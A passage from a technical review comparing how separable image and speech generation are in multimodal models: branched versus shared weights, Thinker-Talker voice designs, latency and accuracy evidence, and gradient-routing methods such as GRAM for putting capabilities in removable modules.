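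| Branch for all visual tokens | Both tasks | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 83.1 | 7.97 |
| Branch for generated images only | Both tasks | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 82.3 | 7.90 |

Higher is better in every column. The three understanding scores are averages that together cover 19 tests. GenEval2 and DPG check whether pictures match their prompts, while HPSv3 predicts how much people would like them.

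With shared weights, learning both tasks improved understanding slightly but made the pictures less attractive, lowering their HPSv3 score from 7.05 to 5.92. The pictures still contained about as much of what the prompts described, and GenEval2 scores barely changed. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they describe generation as substantially worse on all the measures.

The branch for all visual tokens had the opposite problem, since learning both tasks improved the pictures but lowered all three understanding scores. Even the model trained only to interpret images was weaker than its shared-weight counterpart, especially at reading. On InfoVQA, a test with questions about infographics, it scored 52.7 compared with 68.8. The new branch started from random weights, so image tokens no longer passed through the layers in which Qwen3 had learned language.

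The branch for generated images avoided both problems. Its understanding scores were at least as good as the shared model's, and its pictures were close to the best in the table. The difference was largest on the GenEval2 prompts that specify where objects should be, where the branch scored 56.1 and the shared model that had learned both tasks scored 33.7.

This is also the layout whose branch a developer can delete without losing image input, so the more separable of the two branched designs was better overall in this experiment.

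### Were the models the same size?

Wu and colleagues did not match parameter counts. They don't report totals, but both branched layouts add a second set of transformer weights. The branched models therefore had nearly twice as many weights in those layers, although each token still passed through only one set. Some of their advantage may come from this additional capacity rather than from keeping the tasks apart.

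The generation-only models never learned to answer questions about images, so the two tasks could not compete. Among these models, the one with a visual branch still scored 0.67 higher on HPSv3 than the one with shared weights (7.72 versus 7.05). Among the models that learned both tasks, the one with a branch for generated images led the shared model by 1.98. This suggests that roughly a third of that lead does not depend on competition from image understanding. That third could come from the extra weights, or from pictures no longer sharing weights with text.

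A shared model with twice as many weights would match the branched one in memory but use about twice as much computation per token, so no single comparison is fair in every respect. A developer limited by memory should compare models of equal total size, and one limited by the cost of running the model should compare them at equal computation. The experiment comes close to an equal-computation comparison but provides little evidence about models of equal total size.

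The best layout also had an advantage in its training data. Wu and colleagues added a reconstruction task, equal to about 20 percent of the original mixture, in which the model had to produce a complete image from one with half its tokens masked. They did not train single-task versions of this layout, so its scores do not show how much it gained from learning both tasks. The scores also have no error ranges, and differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

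### Why shared weights can hurt one task

Rao and Rachuri measured one possible source of the trouble when they tuned Janus-Pro on pairs of better and worse outputs. The gradient for image generation was 11 to 14 times as long as the one for understanding, so it moved the shared weights much further. They attribute most of this to sequence length. An image in Janus-Pro has 576 tokens and a typical answer has between 30 and 100, and the training objective adds up a term for every token. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the ratio of the two lengths was

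ρ = ‖g_U‖ / ‖g_G‖ = 0.073,

where g_U is the gradient for understanding and g_G the one for generation. Understanding contributed ρ / (1 + ρ), or about 7 percent, of the two lengths added together.

On this account, understanding should suffer whenever the two tasks share weights. In Wu and colleagues' shared model, generation suffered instead, even though they gave the image loss ten times the weight of the text loss. They think this happened because the pretrained language weights already favour understanding and pull the shared representations in that direction. The two experiments differ a good deal, since one is light tuning of a finished model and the other is full training, but together they suggest that token counts alone don't predict which task will suffer.

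Developers can also rebalance the losses and keep the weights shared. Rao and Rachuri tried this by giving understanding about 93 percent of the total loss weight. Understanding no longer declined, but the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. Separate weights are one of several remedies, though they have better experimental support in these two papers. Wu and colleagues mention another possible solution, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks. Such models could make image output harder to withhold if the same experts served both tasks.

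### What the tasks learn from each other

Training the tasks separately prevents competition between them, but it also prevents either from benefiting the other. To look for such benefits, Wu and colleagues froze the shared models and trained small networks to read object categories, object outlines and depth from the internal vectors. The model trained on both tasks had more of this information in its vectors than the understanding-only model, especially in the early and middle layers. In the layout with a branch for all visual tokens, training on understanding data brought the vectors for generated images closer to those for the matching text.

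The team then tested whether the tasks help each other when they require the same knowledge. They used the layout with a branch for generated images, so the results apply to separate weights trained together. In the first test, one model learned to solve geometry problems, and a second also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams. The second model scored 65.39 on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems, compared with 59.90 for the first. On MathVerse, a broader test of mathematics with diagrams, the second model scored 63.15 and the first 60.13.

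A third model received the same diagrams but had to describe them, or the change between two versions, in words. It reached 63.56 on Geometry3K, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on making images. On a second geometry test, PGPS9K, it scored 73.90, slightly above the 73.40 of the model that could draw. On MathVerse, however, it fell to 59.11, below the model without additional data. Learning to draw seems to have helped the model with other mathematics, but a developer interested only in geometry could get much of the benefit from text.

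Image understanding and generation both improved in two further experiments. The first used 359,000 icons in SVG, a format that stores a picture as drawing commands. Training on both tasks raised the score for turning an icon into code from 80.64 to 81.70 and the score for turning code into an icon from 80.21 to 86.52. In the second, learning to predict unseen views of rooms and objects raised the average on nine spatial tests from 57.15 to 59.01, and the model's predicted views also became more accurate.

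Drawing can improve the language weights even though no generated image token passes through them, because the two branches share attention. In the notation of the first section, an image token i collects information from each text token j in proportion to an attention weight aᵢⱼ. Its result is oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·xⱼ·W_V(text), plus a similar sum over image tokens. If gᵢ is the gradient of the image loss with respect to oᵢ, then the gradient that reaches the text branch's value matrix, when the attention weights are held fixed, is

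∂L(image)/∂W_V(text) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·xⱼᵀ·gᵢ

As long as image tokens attend to text, the image loss generally trains the language branch to provide information that is useful for generating images. LMFusion prevents this by freezing the language branch.

### The cost of separate training

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *UMM-JEPA*, directly estimate how much separate training reduces the quality of image generation. They trained several models from the same Qwen3-1.7B checkpoint. One learned only to interpret images. Another, the UMM-JEPA model, also learned to predict the vectors an image encoder would produce for a described picture, first for a coarse version and then for finer ones. Neither learned to produce pixels. Zhou and colleagues then connected each model to the same public image generator, FLUX.2, using the same training recipe.

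FLUX.2 scored 81.2 percent on GenEval when connected to UMM-JEPA and 70.5 when connected to the understanding-only model, which had never learned anything about generation. On DPG the scores were 83.75 and 72.41. The understanding-only model did hardly better on GenEval than a backbone trained only on text, which scored 69.2. FLUX.2 scores 78.6 on GenEval with its own text encoder, according to a published result that Zhou and colleagues cite, so connecting it to the understanding-only model made it worse at following prompts.

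The 11-point difference comes from one small backbone and one training recipe, and separate training doesn't always produce weak generators. MetaQuery and BLIP3-o, which also have frozen backbones, did about as well as UMM-JEPA on GenEval, though both used much larger language models and MetaQuery used rewritten prompts. A stronger backbone or more training of the connection can apparently make up much of the difference.

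A developer who freezes the backbone cannot damage its existing image understanding, but gives up any improvement that learning to generate could have brought. That improvement was considerable in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where UMM-JEPA, which learned generation, averaged 51.71 on 16 visual tests, compared with 46.36 for the understanding-only model. The models that learned generation had seen 10 billion additional tokens of images and text, so the team also trained an understanding-only model on those tokens as captioning. Its averages hardly changed, which shows that the gain came from the way the model learned and not from additional data alone.

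### Two models in sequence

A chain of two complete models is the easiest system to take apart. Wu and colleagues compared such a chain with a single model on difficult image edits, where the request only implies the change to make. For example, a user might ask what a scene would look like some time later, and the system has to work out what should change before it can draw the result.

Three models were trained from the same checkpoint on the same editing examples. A planner wrote an explicit instruction from the source image and the request. An executor generated the edited image from the source image, the request and the instruction. The third model wrote the instruction and then generated the image itself.

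The single model scored higher than the pair on both RISEBench (18.88 to 16.66) and KRIS-Bench (68.33 to 66.48). It did better in every category that Wu and colleagues report except logical puzzles on RISEBench, where it scored 9.41 and the pair scored 11.76.

These differences are modest, and the one on RISEBench is weak evidence. Its category scores are consistent with a test of 360 cases, in which the pair would have solved 60 and the single model 68, a gap that chance could easily produce. The single model also scored higher on KRIS-Bench, so it probably has a small real advantage. The pair's executor could see the original picture, and a generator that received only the written instruction would probably have done worse.

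The winning model was not fully shared, although the result is sometimes used to argue for unified models. It kept generation in a separate branch, which its developers could remove before a release. Its advantages over the pair were end-to-end training and direct access to the vectors behind the written plan.

A comparison of released models suggests that a looser connection need not seriously hurt performance. In UmniBench, Liu and colleagues have each model draw a scene, edit it twice and answer questions about its own pictures. The tightly coupled BAGEL scored 75.14 and the loosely coupled UniPic2 scored 74.86. UniPic2 did better in the first round of editing and BAGEL in the second, which required the model to replace one of the objects and work out the consequences. These results show that a developer can build a competitive system with an easily removable generator, but they don't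 isolate the effect of the connection, because the two models also differ in size, data and components.

### Why other comparisons find a loss

The experiments so far suggest that learning to generate images usually helps a model interpret them, provided that the design keeps the tasks from interfering. A larger comparison of released models points in the opposite direction. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, published in March 2026, collected 3,000 questions about images, from geometry and physics to mazes and optical illusions. They paired each unified model with an understanding-only model, where possible the one its developers had started from, and calculated

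Δ = accuracy of the unified model − accuracy of its understanding-only counterpart.

Wen and colleagues report this figure for 17 models that answered without drawing anything first. It was negative for 13 of them, and the median was −2.46 points. MammothModa2 had the largest loss, at 7.78 points. They call this an "alignment tax" and attribute it to coupling generation and understanding in the same parameters.

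Their data do not isolate that cause, because a unified model differs from its counterpart in everything its developers did after the two diverged, including the amount and quality of the training data. Wen and colleagues reject forgetting as an explanation because the developers kept training these models on understanding data as well. But that data may have been worse than the original company's, and a model can get worse at a task while still being trained on it.

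Some of the pairs are also only approximate. BAGEL and Show-o2 were built from language models that could not process images, so neither has a true counterpart. Wen and colleagues compared both with LLaVA-OneVision instead. BAGEL scored 2.49 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision, and Show-o2 scored 1.76 points lower. Because LLaVA-OneVision is a separate model, these differences do not measure how learning to generate images affected BAGEL or Show-o2.

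Zhou and colleagues retrained the Show-o2 method under controlled conditions. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B with the same encoder, the retrained model averaged about 50.4 on their 16 visual tests, while the understanding-only model trained on the same data averaged 46.4. The method improved understanding in this comparison, though it seems to reduce it in the other. The two comparisons also use different tests, but the change of baseline is probably the main reason their results differ.

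Zhou and colleagues later tuned all the models in their controlled comparison on the same 120,000 examples of image understanding. On nine specialised tests, such as reading charts and locating objects, Show-o2's lead over the understanding-only model shrank from 6.2 points to 0.7, while UMM-JEPA kept a lead of 3.7. Ordinary training on questions and answers may therefore be able to supply much of the apparent benefit of learning to generate images.

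The models' starting points may also explain part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' model had to learn to interpret pixels from scratch, so any additional training on images could teach it something useful. Many of the models in Wen and colleagues' comparison started from well-trained vision systems, which further training could improve less and damage more.

The studies agree more closely about where generation helps. Wen and colleagues found improvements mainly in spatial tasks and optical illusions, and Wu and colleagues' shared model improved most on visual and spatial detail. However, the clearest figures in *UniG2U-Bench* come from selected subtasks. Show-o2 gained 5.0 points on five of these, but only 0.4 points on the full spatial category.

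The comparison of released models is still useful to a developer choosing among designs, because it shows that teams who add image generation have often ended up with worse image understanding than an existing model would have given them. Models with frozen backbones mostly avoid this problem, and Wen and colleagues excluded them from the calculation for direct answers because their weights had not changed. A branch used only for generated images should also reduce the risk, but BAGEL is the comparison's main example of that design, and it has no true counterpart.

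### Training together and shipping apart

Withholding requires separate weights but not separate training, so a developer could train both branches together, publish one, and leave the other on its servers. The published branch would keep whatever it had learned from generation. If the geometry model were released this way, it would keep its higher score on Geometry3K but would not be able to draw.

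This is an inference from the design, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report deleting a generation branch and testing what remains. The inference is fairly safe for questions about images, though. As with BAGEL, answering them doesn't involve the generation branch, so the model should get exactly the same understanding scores without it.

Withholding the generation branch could still leave some generation training in the release. Wu and colleagues placed 16 new layers before the original language model, but their diagrams don't show them. If photographs and noisy images both pass through these layers, the developer would have to publish them, because image input depends on them. A developer who intends to withhold the generator would do better to give noisy images separate entry layers too.

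The stripped model would lose the ability, which some unified models have, to draw an intermediate picture and look at it before answering. This can help with understanding, but Wen and colleagues found that it usually lowered accuracy because errors in the drawing misled the model. Accuracy fell from 32.2 to 24.2 percent for Ovis-U1 and from 31.6 to 26.6 percent for Show-o2. BAGEL was an exception on tasks with many steps. Its accuracy rose from 2.1 to 28.1 percent on mazes and from 0.9 to 19.5 percent on sliding puzzles, though its overall score rose by less than half a point. For now, most users of a stripped model would miss little, but the loss would grow as models learned to draw more reliably.

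Training an image-generation branch that the developer will withhold also takes a lot of computation. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, about 70 percent of the examples were for generation or editing. A developer who wanted only better image understanding could use that computation to train on more questions and answers, or on text descriptions like those in the geometry test. Training the branches together and withholding the image generator makes more sense for a company that needs the generator for its own service anyway and would like to publish the rest.

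How easily outsiders could rebuild the missing branch is less certain, since the released language branch was trained to support it. The closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which the same public generator scored about 11 points higher with a backbone trained to predict image vectors than with one that was not. But UMM-JEPA predicts those vectors with the shared backbone itself, and nothing had been removed from it. A language branch that had only supported a separate generator would probably retain less that could help a new one.

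A direct test would need two released branches, one trained together with a generation branch and one trained without it. Researchers could then train the same new generation branch beside each and record the GPU-hours needed to reach a given image quality. If the jointly trained version needed far fewer, the developer would have to choose between better image understanding and making image generation harder to rebuild.

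## What does separability cost in speech?

Speech output has an obvious point of separation, because a system can write the words of an answer before it speaks them. Voice systems differ in how much they pass to the speech component besides this text. Passing only text makes the voice easy to remove, but it can make responses slower and less expressive.

### Three ways to produce a spoken answer

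The oldest design is a cascade, a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, a language model writes an answer, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. The text-to-speech system sends nothing back to the language model, so a developer can leave out speech output without changing the written answers. If the model takes in sound directly, as Apertus 1.5 does, the developer can also leave out the recogniser, which causes many of the faults in cascades.

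In a Thinker-Talker model, the Talker, which produces the speech, can use some of what the Thinker has computed. The Talker in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni used the Thinker's hidden states (its internal vectors), according to *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026). In its successor, Qwen3-Omni, the Thinker passes the Talker its sound and image features in chunks, and the text of the answer as it is generated. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, the Talker predicts the first code and a small additional network predicts the rest. Code2Wav then turns the codes into sound.

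A developer can leave out all three speech networks. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* describes a test in which the Thinker alone still answered spoken input in text but needed an external program to produce speech.

Moshi produces words and sound in one loop. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, built its backbone from Helium, their own text model with 7 billion parameters. Every 80 milliseconds the backbone takes in 17 tokens: one for the text of Moshi's own speech, eight for its own sound and eight for the user's. If V(s) stands for the 17 tokens at step s, the backbone computes

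z(s) = Backbone(V(0), …, V(s−1)).

A linear layer chooses the next text token from z(s). A smaller network, the Depth Transformer, then chooses the eight codes for Moshi's sound one at a time, using z(s) and the tokens already chosen in that step. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

A separate network, the Depth Transformer, chooses Moshi's speech codes, so a developer could technically leave it out along with the decoder of the codec, Mimi. But the Depth Transformer does much less than a Talker. It starts fresh at every step, so anything that connects one moment of speech to the next, such as a rising tone, has to come through the backbone. The backbone also takes Moshi's own sound codes as input at the next step. Without them, its input would differ from anything in its speech training, and its text might get worse until someone retrained it. It would probably still handle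 plain text, which made up half of the batches in Moshi's pretraining. In practice, Kyutai's *Moshi open-source release* (2024) included the weights of both Moshi and Mimi.

Other models alternate stretches of text and speech codes in a single sequence. Step-Audio 2 even scores both with one output head, although it can also output text alone.

| Design | Weights to leave out | What still works | Where the delivery was learned |
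|---|---|---|---|
| Text model and text-to-speech system | The text-to-speech system | Everything in text | In the part left out |
| Thinker-Talker | Talker, additional network, Code2Wav | Text answers to all inputs | Mostly in the part left out |
| Moshi | Depth Transformer, Mimi's decoder | Plain text, but conversation may need retraining | Largely in the backbone |
| Step-Audio 2 | Speech rows of the output head, decoder for speech codes | Answers in text alone | Largely in the backbone |

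The entries for Moshi and Step-Audio 2 are inferences from their structure, not results of removal tests.

### What text leaves out

A rough calculation shows how narrow a channel text is. English speech contains three to four text tokens per second, according to Défossez and colleagues, and Helium's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Picking one entry takes about 15 bits, so text carries at most

4 × 15 = 60 bits per second.

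The codec in Apertus 1.5 produces 40 codes per second from a codebook of 4,096, which gives

40 × 12 = 480 bits per second.

Some of the additional information is background noise and other detail that no listener needs. The rest includes the speaker's identity, accent and emotion.

Ordinary text also leaves out timing. A transcript shows that someone agreed, but not that she hesitated for two seconds first. It also usually separates speech into turns. Research cited by Défossez and colleagues found that people talk over each other for 10 to 20 percent of spoken time. A conventional cascade waits until the user seems to have finished. Moshi processes both voices continuously, so it can say "I see" while the user is talking.

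Hidden states can carry some of what text leaves out. The vectors for a user's speech may contain traces of a trembling voice, and a Talker that receives them can speak the same words more gently. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives the example of speech translation, in which the translated sentence should keep the speaker's rhythm and timbre.

However, hidden states tie the Talker to one Thinker. Let h be the Thinker's last hidden vector and wₖ the output row for text token k. For any invertible matrix A, a second Thinker could use the vector Ah and the rows (A⁻¹)ᵀwₖ. It would write exactly the same text, because

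((A⁻¹)ᵀwₖ)·(Ah) = wₖ·h,

but a Talker trained on h would receive unfamiliar vectors and probably produce garbled speech. Ordinary retraining also changes hidden states, so a developer who updates the Thinker may have to adapt the Talker. An outsider can still train a new speech generator on a released Thinker's hidden states, as Fang and colleagues did with Llama 3.1.

Qwen3-Omni made the Talker less dependent on the Thinker by giving it the answer only as text. The Qwen team argues that text tokens and their embeddings carry equivalent information. That is true of the vectors at the Thinker's input, which depend only on the tokens, but vectors from deeper layers may also contain information about what the model will write next or what mood the answer should have. The team doesn't report a comparison with and without the deeper-layer vectors, so it is unclear how much the change reduced the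 speech's expressiveness.

### How much delay does a separate voice add?

People take about 230 milliseconds on average to reply to each other, according to a study of ten languages that Défossez and colleagues cite. They report that Moshi has a theoretical delay of 160 milliseconds, the length of two steps, and a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice.

The theoretical delay of Qwen3-Omni, 234 milliseconds for audio input, is the sum of five stages:

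72 (preparing the input) + 88 (first text token) + 57 (Talker) + 14 (remaining codes) + 3 (Code2Wav) = 234

The speech parts account for only 74 milliseconds of the delay. Most of it arises before the Talker starts, in parts that a text-only release would keep. An external text-to-speech system would probably add more than 74 milliseconds, because it can't process the conversation in advance as the Talker does. The delay also depends heavily on load, and the Qwen team's figure rises to 1,172 milliseconds with six simultaneous requests.

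These are the developers' own figures. In the outside test, the Thinker took 516 milliseconds to get from audio to text on one H200 processor, compared with 160 in the Qwen team's calculation, though the two figures may not measure the same point in the answer. For the newer Qwen3.5-Omni, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives theoretical delays of 235 milliseconds for the Flash version and 435 for the larger Plus. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports that a later Flash model generates speech at about 6.5 times playback speed once it has started, as measured by the developer through its online service.

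Cascades can be much slower. *Conversation Coach* (2026), on a tool for rehearsing difficult conversations at work, compares Amazon's speech model Nova Sonic 2 with a cascade built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median delay before the first sound was 1.4 seconds for Nova Sonic 2 and 4.2 seconds for the cascade. The two systems use different language models, so the 2.8-second difference can't be attributed to separation alone.

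Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, built another cascade, LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 solves a problem and a smaller model turns the solution into spoken explanations. It took 9.7 seconds to transcribe the question and another 0.8 seconds to start speaking, for a total of 10.5 seconds. A model that takes in sound directly and lacks only speech output would avoid the transcription step.

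| System | Design | Delay before first sound | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Words and sound in one loop | 0.20 s | Developers |
| Moshi | Words and sound in one loop | 0.13 s | Lin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Omni | Thinker-Talker | 0.23 s, theoretical | Developers |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | Thinker-Talker | 0.44 s, theoretical | Developers |
| Nova Sonic 2 | Single speech model | 1.4 s | *Conversation Coach* |
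| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with speech programs | Cascade | 4.2 s | *Conversation Coach* |
| LiveAnswer | Cascade | 10.5 s | Lin and colleagues |

Developers can also make a cascade faster. *ChipChat* (2025) describes one whose recogniser, speech generator and vocoder all process a continuous stream, so they don't have to wait for a complete recording or answer. The paper also notes that many integrated models lose time because their encoders process sound in large blocks.

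### Does a separate voice sound worse?

Word error rate is the share of words that come out wrong when a speech recogniser transcribes generated speech. In a comparison by the Qwen team, Qwen3-Omni read supplied sentences in a cloned voice with a word error rate of 1.39 percent in English and 1.07 percent in Chinese. CosyVoice 3, a separate text-to-speech system, had rates of 1.45 and 0.71 percent. A separate voice can therefore read at least as accurately as a Talker.

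Error rates were higher when systems had to answer difficult questions. Lin and colleagues measured 19.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, 12.2 for Moshi and 7.5 for LiveAnswer. The systems gave different answers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the design, but they don't suggest that integration improves accuracy.

A Talker also has to keep pace with text that is still arriving. Qwen3.5-Omni uses a rule called ARIA, which prevents the running ratio of speech tokens to text tokens from exceeding the ratio for the whole utterance. If an answer has 35 text tokens and 125 speech tokens, the model can have produced at most 25 speech tokens by the seventh text token. The Qwen team says this reduces skipped words, mispronunciations and misread numbers.

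The evidence on naturalness conflicts. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni scored 4.32 on an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings for translations out of English, while two cascades scored 2.66 and 2.41. In *Conversation Coach*, Nova Sonic 2 scored 4.43 on a different predictor and the cascade scored 4.41. Neither comparison used the same language model in both designs. The quality of each cascade's text-to-speech system probably explains much of the difference between the results.

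A natural voice can still have the wrong tone for the conversation, and none of these comparisons tests for that while keeping the language model the same. The closest controlled evidence concerns speech input. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares models that take in speech directly with cascades that use the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The models retained information about how people spoke but did not use it, which the paper attributes to their training objectives rather than their architecture.

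If that also applies to output, giving hidden states to a Talker is not enough to produce a suitable tone. Text can also carry some of the missing information. Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker accepts a written description of the desired voice, so a text model could write similar directions for a separate speech generator. These directions are coarser than a recording of the user, but they don't tie the generator to one backbone.

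### Does a model reason worse when it speaks?

The best evidence comes from Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*. They gave two models the same spoken questions and had each answer once in text alone and once in text and speech together. Both models, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, alternate between text and speech codes when they speak. The output-mode gap is

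accuracy of text-only answers − accuracy of the text written while speaking.

The gap doesn't include any difficulty in understanding speech, because the model and the questions stay the same. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that separate problem in all four models it covers, which score lower on spoken questions than on written ones.

| Model | Test | Text alone | Text while speaking | Audible answer |
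|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | Spoken-MQA | 75.3 | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | GSM8K | 69.2 | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct | Spoken-MQA | 66.3 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct | GSM8K | 58.2 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

When Step-Audio-2-mini answered the mathematical questions in Spoken-MQA aloud, the percentage it got right fell by more than half. Most of the errors were already in the model's text, and converting it to sound added only a few percentage points. On other mathematical reasoning questions, the gap between text and speech was 8.2 points when the model gave short answers and 19.0 when Tan and colleagues asked it to reason step by step.

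They point to the speech codes the model has already produced, which become part of the context for its next words. To reduce the effect, they used the model's text-only mode as a teacher. At each text position, the teacher received the question and the text so far. The student also received the speech codes and learned to match the teacher's probabilities. After Step-Audio-2-mini was trained on about 28,000 prompts, its accuracy while speaking rose from 32.5 to 58.9 percent on Spoken-MQA.

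The audible answers improved much less, from 28.7 to 36.2 percent, and on GSM8K they didn't improve at all. The gain also depended on an extra training objective that kept the model's predictions of speech codes close to its original predictions. Without it, the text was about as accurate, but only 29.7 percent of the audible answers on Spoken-MQA were correct. Text and speech share weights in this model, so training one can disturb the other.

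A Thinker-Talker model avoids this particular problem because the Talker's speech codes never enter the Thinker's context. A text model with a separate voice also avoids it. Separability seems to be an advantage for reasoning.

The Qwen team tested whether learning to process sound and images weakened the Thinker. Its pretrained model scored 81.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 81.2 for a text-only model that the team trained on the same text. The finished models differ more. Qwen3-Omni Instruct scored 76.0 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, while its text-only counterpart scored 90.0. Qwen3-Omni did better on the AIME mathematics competition, 65.0 to 61.3. The claim of no loss is therefore better supported for the pretrained model than for the released one. All these tests used text answers, so they don't measure reasoning in speech.

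A system with a separate voice can still lose accuracy if it has to rewrite the answer for listeners. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 74.8 percent of competition problems in text, while LiveAnswer, which used GPT-5 for the reasoning, solved 59.1 percent. They attribute most of the loss to the smaller model that narrated the solution. On a test that required exact wording from long documents, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 0.2 percent. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025) proposes letting a model reason in its usual form and training a second model to put the result into speakable language. It reports little loss of accuracy.

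Lin and colleagues also found that OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1 percent of the competition problems, almost 69 points below GPT-5. They treat this gap as evidence that live speech conflicts with careful reasoning. But GPT-4o, an older OpenAI text model, solved only 10.4 percent, so much of the gap may reflect a weaker model rather than speech.

### Is speech easier to separate than images?

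Speech output is easier to separate than image output because the words are already a useful answer without the voice, whereas a written description leaves most of a picture undecided. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) finds that models trained on speech alone produce much less fluent language than text models, and that adding an internal text stream closes much of the gap. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a text output even in a closely integrated voice model.

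Separating speech generation from the language model has only small drawbacks for a voice assistant that takes turns with its user. The Qwen team calculates that a Talker adds less than a tenth of a second of delay. Separate speech generators can read text as accurately as integrated ones, and the language model reasons at least as well. An external text-to-speech system may add more delay and lose some expression, but no matched comparison shows how much.

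Separability has a greater drawback in conversations where both sides can speak at once. Qwen3.5-Omni can recognise when a user means to interrupt, but Moshi goes further by processing its own voice and the user's at every step. A developer could in principle give a separable model the same information. Among the designs compared here, though, Moshi handles overlapping speech most fully and is also one of the hardest to release without its voice.

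## Can a model be trained so that a capability sits in removable weights?

A Talker or an image branch is easy to remove because its developers gave it separate weights and sent only certain tokens through them. In a shared backbone, training determines where a capability ends up, and it usually spreads over weights that other capabilities also use. Gradient routing is a training method that gives the developer some control over where a capability ends up. The developer labels part of the training data, lets those examples update only chosen weights, and deletes those weights after training. So far, researchers have used it mainly to remove knowledge and behaviour from text models.

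### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest version, an example x changes a weight θⱼ by the rule

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mⱼ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

where L is the loss and η is the size of the step. The mask mⱼ(x) is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. All weights still contribute to the model's prediction, so the mask affects only what the model learns from the example.

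In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. They added new neurons to some layers, directed most of the learning from those stories into the new neurons, and then deleted these neurons. A short round of training on the other stories repaired some of the damage this caused.

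The obvious alternative is data filtering, or training from scratch without the forest stories. When all the forest stories had labels, filtering was the hardest method to undo. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the capability, though the model also got worse at the other stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Neurons that have specialised in forests also respond to unlabelled forest stories and reduce the model's error on them, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

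Deleting the chosen weights can also harm unrelated abilities. In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 words related to virology into a fixed set of neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had also been using them for other text. The team then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two examples. Afterwards, the loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text.

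Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by switching off the removable weights for part of the ordinary training data, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method used about 6 percent more compute to reach the same general performance. To test how well the removal held, they retrained the model on biology until it matched a model that had kept the subject, which took 92 million tokens. The same test took 85 million tokens for a model whose training data had excluded biology articles, and 92 million for one with a broader filter.

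The same test took only 13 million tokens after RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method. RMU tries to remove a capability from a finished model by corrupting the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. Chameleon's damaged output rows were a cruder form of after-the-fact suppression, and outsiders reversed it even more easily.

### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026). Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is mainly for controlling access to models on a company's own servers. For example, a vaccine laboratory might get a model with virology knowledge, while the general public gets the same model without it. The researchers also suggest that developers could delete modules before an open-weight release.

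Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately after attention has combined information from the sequence. GRAM keeps this network as the core module and adds a much smaller auxiliary module for each specialist domain. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core module, E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core module is always on. In the 800-million-parameter model, it has 6,400 hidden units and each auxiliary module has 640, which adds 49.2 million weights per domain.

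Each training batch has a label that determines which modules run and which weights learn. With the settings for the 800-million-parameter model, the rules are:

- On ordinary data, the core module runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen auxiliary module also runs and learns, which teaches the core to cope with modules being on or off.
- On specialist data, such as virology papers, the core and the matching module run. The virology module always learns, but the core learns from only half of these batches.
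- All other auxiliary modules stay off and learn nothing.

The core weights include the core module, the attention layers, the input table and the output head. To suppress virology, the developer sets the virology module's m to zero in every layer. This leaves the module in the files, so for an open-weight release the developer would also have to delete it.

### Measuring what remains

A higher loss on virology text shows that a model has got worse at virology, but it is hard to tell how much a given difference matters. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each domain as training proceeds. They then fit a curve L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α) to these values, where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Reading the curve backwards gives L⁻¹, the step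 at which the baseline reached a particular loss. The score is

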